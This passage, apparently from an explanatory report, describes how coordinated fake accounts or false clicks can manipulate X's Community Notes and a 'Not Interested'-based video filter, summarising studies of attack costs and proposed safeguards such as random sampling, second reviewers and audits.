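| The rejected note, after fake support at +0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Yes |

Another hundred "helpful" ratings from people at −0.5 would not help the rejected note, because the average on that side is already 1. But suppose only ten people at +0.5 had rated it, all "not helpful". Fifteen fake accounts that the model also places at +0.5 could rate it "helpful", raising that side's average to 0.6 and getting the note shown.

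### Faking agreement between opponents

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), presented in July, measured how many colluding ratings such an attack would need. Four of its seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, which let them deploy a defence but also gave them an interest in making the system look good.

The attack works because the model infers a rater's outlook entirely from past ratings. One person can use several accounts to rate other notes as people with different outlooks would, then use them all to support the same target. In a simulation, 100 accounts covered much of the range of real raters' outlooks.

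The researchers used X's public data up to January 2025, which contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes, to calculate how many extra ratings would push recent notes above the display threshold. Among notes with at least ten ratings and a below-median score, up to 10.7% needed fewer than ten extra ratings. That figure assumes the attacker can imitate even the most extreme raters. It was 7.0% when the attacker could imitate only the outlooks that the simulated accounts had reached. None of the notes that raters had clearly rejected could be pushed above the threshold with so few ratings.

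Selvam and colleagues put the cost at about $30 a note, nearly all of it for the phone numbers that X requires. Reusing accounts across notes would lower the cost per note but make the accounts easier to link.

These results cover only the core formula. X also looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. A note that reaches the public attracts more raters, who may vote it down again. So an attack on the live system would probably need more accounts than the study's figures suggest.

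Selvam and colleagues propose comparing a note's score from all raters with its score from a random sample of users asked to rate it. If the two differ too much, the note stays hidden. Attackers can't choose whom the system asks, so if it asked 1% of users, they would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost to roughly $3,000 a note. X now uses a version of this check based on ratings it requests from contributors. The hundredfold increase comes from the researchers' cost model, not from measurements on X.

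Among other defences, raising the threshold or requiring more ratings would delay good notes, and stricter identity checks would exclude some honest volunteers.

### Voting down a good note

Attackers may also want to hide an accurate note. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When about 20% of the raters worked together against accurate notes with one political slant, none of those notes appeared, while other notes were unaffected. If the honest raters were also polarised or chose notes according to their slant, as few as 5% of raters working together could hide nearly all the targeted notes.

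These percentages represent far more people than the handful of ratings in Selvam and colleagues' attack, which targeted one note at a time. The attackers in Truong and colleagues' study were suppressing a whole category of notes.

Even in simulations with only honest raters, the algorithm usually left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished. In a smaller simulation where every rater rated every note, it missed only 1.3%. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from how few ratings a typical note gets.

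There is some evidence of organised voting on the real system. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate one note as not helpful. X had been showing the note, but it lost its "helpful" status after about 24 hours. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another. The timing suggests that the appeal worked but doesn't prove it, because notes often disappear anyway. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared.

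The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, warns that crowdsourced community notes could become another means of manipulation in countries with a history of coordinated disinformation networks. It advises leaving those countries out for now.

### When "Not Interested" clicks set the filter

Some recommenders use feedback from users who don't know they are checking anything. Many video services have a "Not Interested" button, and researchers have proposed using its clicks to guarantee that the average share of unwanted recommendations stays within a chosen limit.

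The proposed system predicts how likely each user is to reject each video, and filters out videos above a certain risk. To decide how strict to be, it takes a sample of users and measures what share of their recommendations they rejected. It then chooses the loosest filter that meets

[Q / (Q + 1)] × (average share rejected) + 1 / (Q + 1) ≤ α

where Q is the number of users in the sample and α is the promised limit. The system fills gaps left by the filter with videos that the user has already watched and not rejected.

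The guarantee is useful only if people click the button honestly. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, March 2026) shows that false clicks don't break the guarantee but make the filter too strict. Suppose the limit, α, is 2% and the sample has 3,999 users, 40 of whom reject everything they see. Those 40 account for one percentage point of the limit, so the filter has to keep unwanted videos below 1% for everyone else and may discard many good videos to do so.

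A small group can have a large effect because honest users rarely press the button. De Toni and colleagues tested this offline on data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video service. A group of about 40 users, or 1% of the sample, reduced a standard measure of ranking quality for everyone else by up to 20%. Up to 80% of the recommended videos were ones the user had already seen.

The worst case requires attackers to know the system's hidden risk scores, so that they can reject the videos rated safest. With about eight attackers who each rejected 10% of the videos they saw, quality fell by about 10% when they used the hidden scores and 2% when they used public like counts. The attackers also could not suppress a chosen topic, since rejecting videos on one subject reduced its exposure no more than rejecting the same number at random.

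De Toni and colleagues suggest giving each user a filter based only on that user's clicks, so attackers would spoil only their own recommendations. In the simulation, this restored much of the lost quality and cut repeated videos by about 99%.

The drawback of separate filters is that each needs its own history, which new users don't have and people who rarely press the button build up slowly. The researchers suggest starting new users with a standard setting, or with one borrowed from friends or similar users. Borrowing would let attackers influence new users' filters if they could pass as similar users. Separate filters would also help when nobody is cheating, because a few honest people who press the button constantly can make a shared filter too strict for everyone.

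### Safeguards for people who check

Assigning cases to reviewers at random makes it harder to choose who decides them, which helps against corruption and organised voting. If ten of an operator's 1,000 reviewers take bribes and software assigns appeals at random, a seller's appeal has a 1% chance of reaching one of them. But random assignment wouldn't stop insiders who can restore a listing without an appeal, as some of Amazon's did. The evidence for random assignment comes mainly from Selvam and colleagues' cost model, which concerns volunteers rather than staff.

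A second reviewer can catch errors and makes bribery harder. With the same ten corrupt reviewers, the chance that both people assigned to an appeal are corrupt is about 1 in 11,000. Arora and colleagues' experience supports using a second reviewer to catch errors. By discussing their disagreements, they found gaps in the instructions, which they fixed before going back over earlier cases. However, a second review roughly doubles the work and adds delay, so it makes most sense for severe penalties. A language model could provide one more cheaply, but it might miss the same errors as the first reviewer.

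Audits of staff access are meant to address corruption. An operator can log every reinstatement and look for employees who reopen accounts outside their assigned cases or repeatedly help the same sellers. The Amazon case supports doing this, because at least ten insiders restored listings by hand, but it doesn't show how many of them an audit would have caught. Sellers can also bribe staff for information alone, so the audit has to cover what employees look up as well as what they change.

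Giving more weight to reporters with a good record can defend against malicious complaints. If someone's last 50 reports were all correct, their next one deserves faster attention than a report from a new account. A simulation by Truong and colleagues offers some support for this. In the simulation, X's filter, which ignores raters who match the final verdict on fewer than two-thirds of their ratings, worked well while bad raters were fairly rare. Once bad raters made up about 12% of the total and consistently voted against good notes, they changed the verdicts, so the filter no longer identified them as bad. Checking raters' records against a separate set of expert decisions would avoid that problem.

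An attacker can also build up a good record, as the accounts in *Gaming Consensus* did by rating other notes first. Ignoring everyone without a record would exclude a first-time reporter who knows about a real scheme.

Published reasons help people challenge errors and false complaints. A seller who learns that a copyright notice caused a removal can produce the original design, whereas one who hears only that a page "broke the rules" can't respond. This claim rests mostly on common sense, since none of these studies compares decisions with and without reasons. Publishing the formula and the ratings, as X does for Community Notes, helps attackers as well as researchers. X releases the ratings after a 48-hour delay, which makes attacks harder to plan but doesn't prevent them.

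### Whose interests the checks serve

None of these safeguards stops an operator from using its discretion for its own benefit, which was part of European publishers' complaints about Google's reputation policy. Crowdsourcing the checks doesn't remove this conflict of interest either. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. Human raters still decide which of the AI writers' notes appear, but X has a large influence on what the raters judge.

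Automating the decisions wouldn't make them neutral, because someone at the company still has to choose the rules. In Community Notes, X chose the 0.40 threshold, and a higher one would hide more bad notes but also more good ones. X also chose to describe each person's outlook with a single number, which captures political disagreement fairly well but may miss a dispute that divides people by religion or age. Selvam and colleagues defend this choice, arguing that a model with more numbers might treat differences in tone or humour as opposing views. In the "Not Interested" system, the operator decides how much unwanted material is acceptable.

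One advantage of rules over discretion is that outsiders can test them if the operator publishes them. For example, they can run X's code on invented notes and see whether it treats two groups differently. Truong and colleagues had to use X's system for their study because neither Meta nor TikTok gives access to its data or algorithm. A reviewer's judgement is harder to test, but an operator could let an independent auditor re-judge a random sample of decisions without seeing the original verdicts. The sample would need to include many cases involving the operator's competitors and business partners, where favouritism is most likely.
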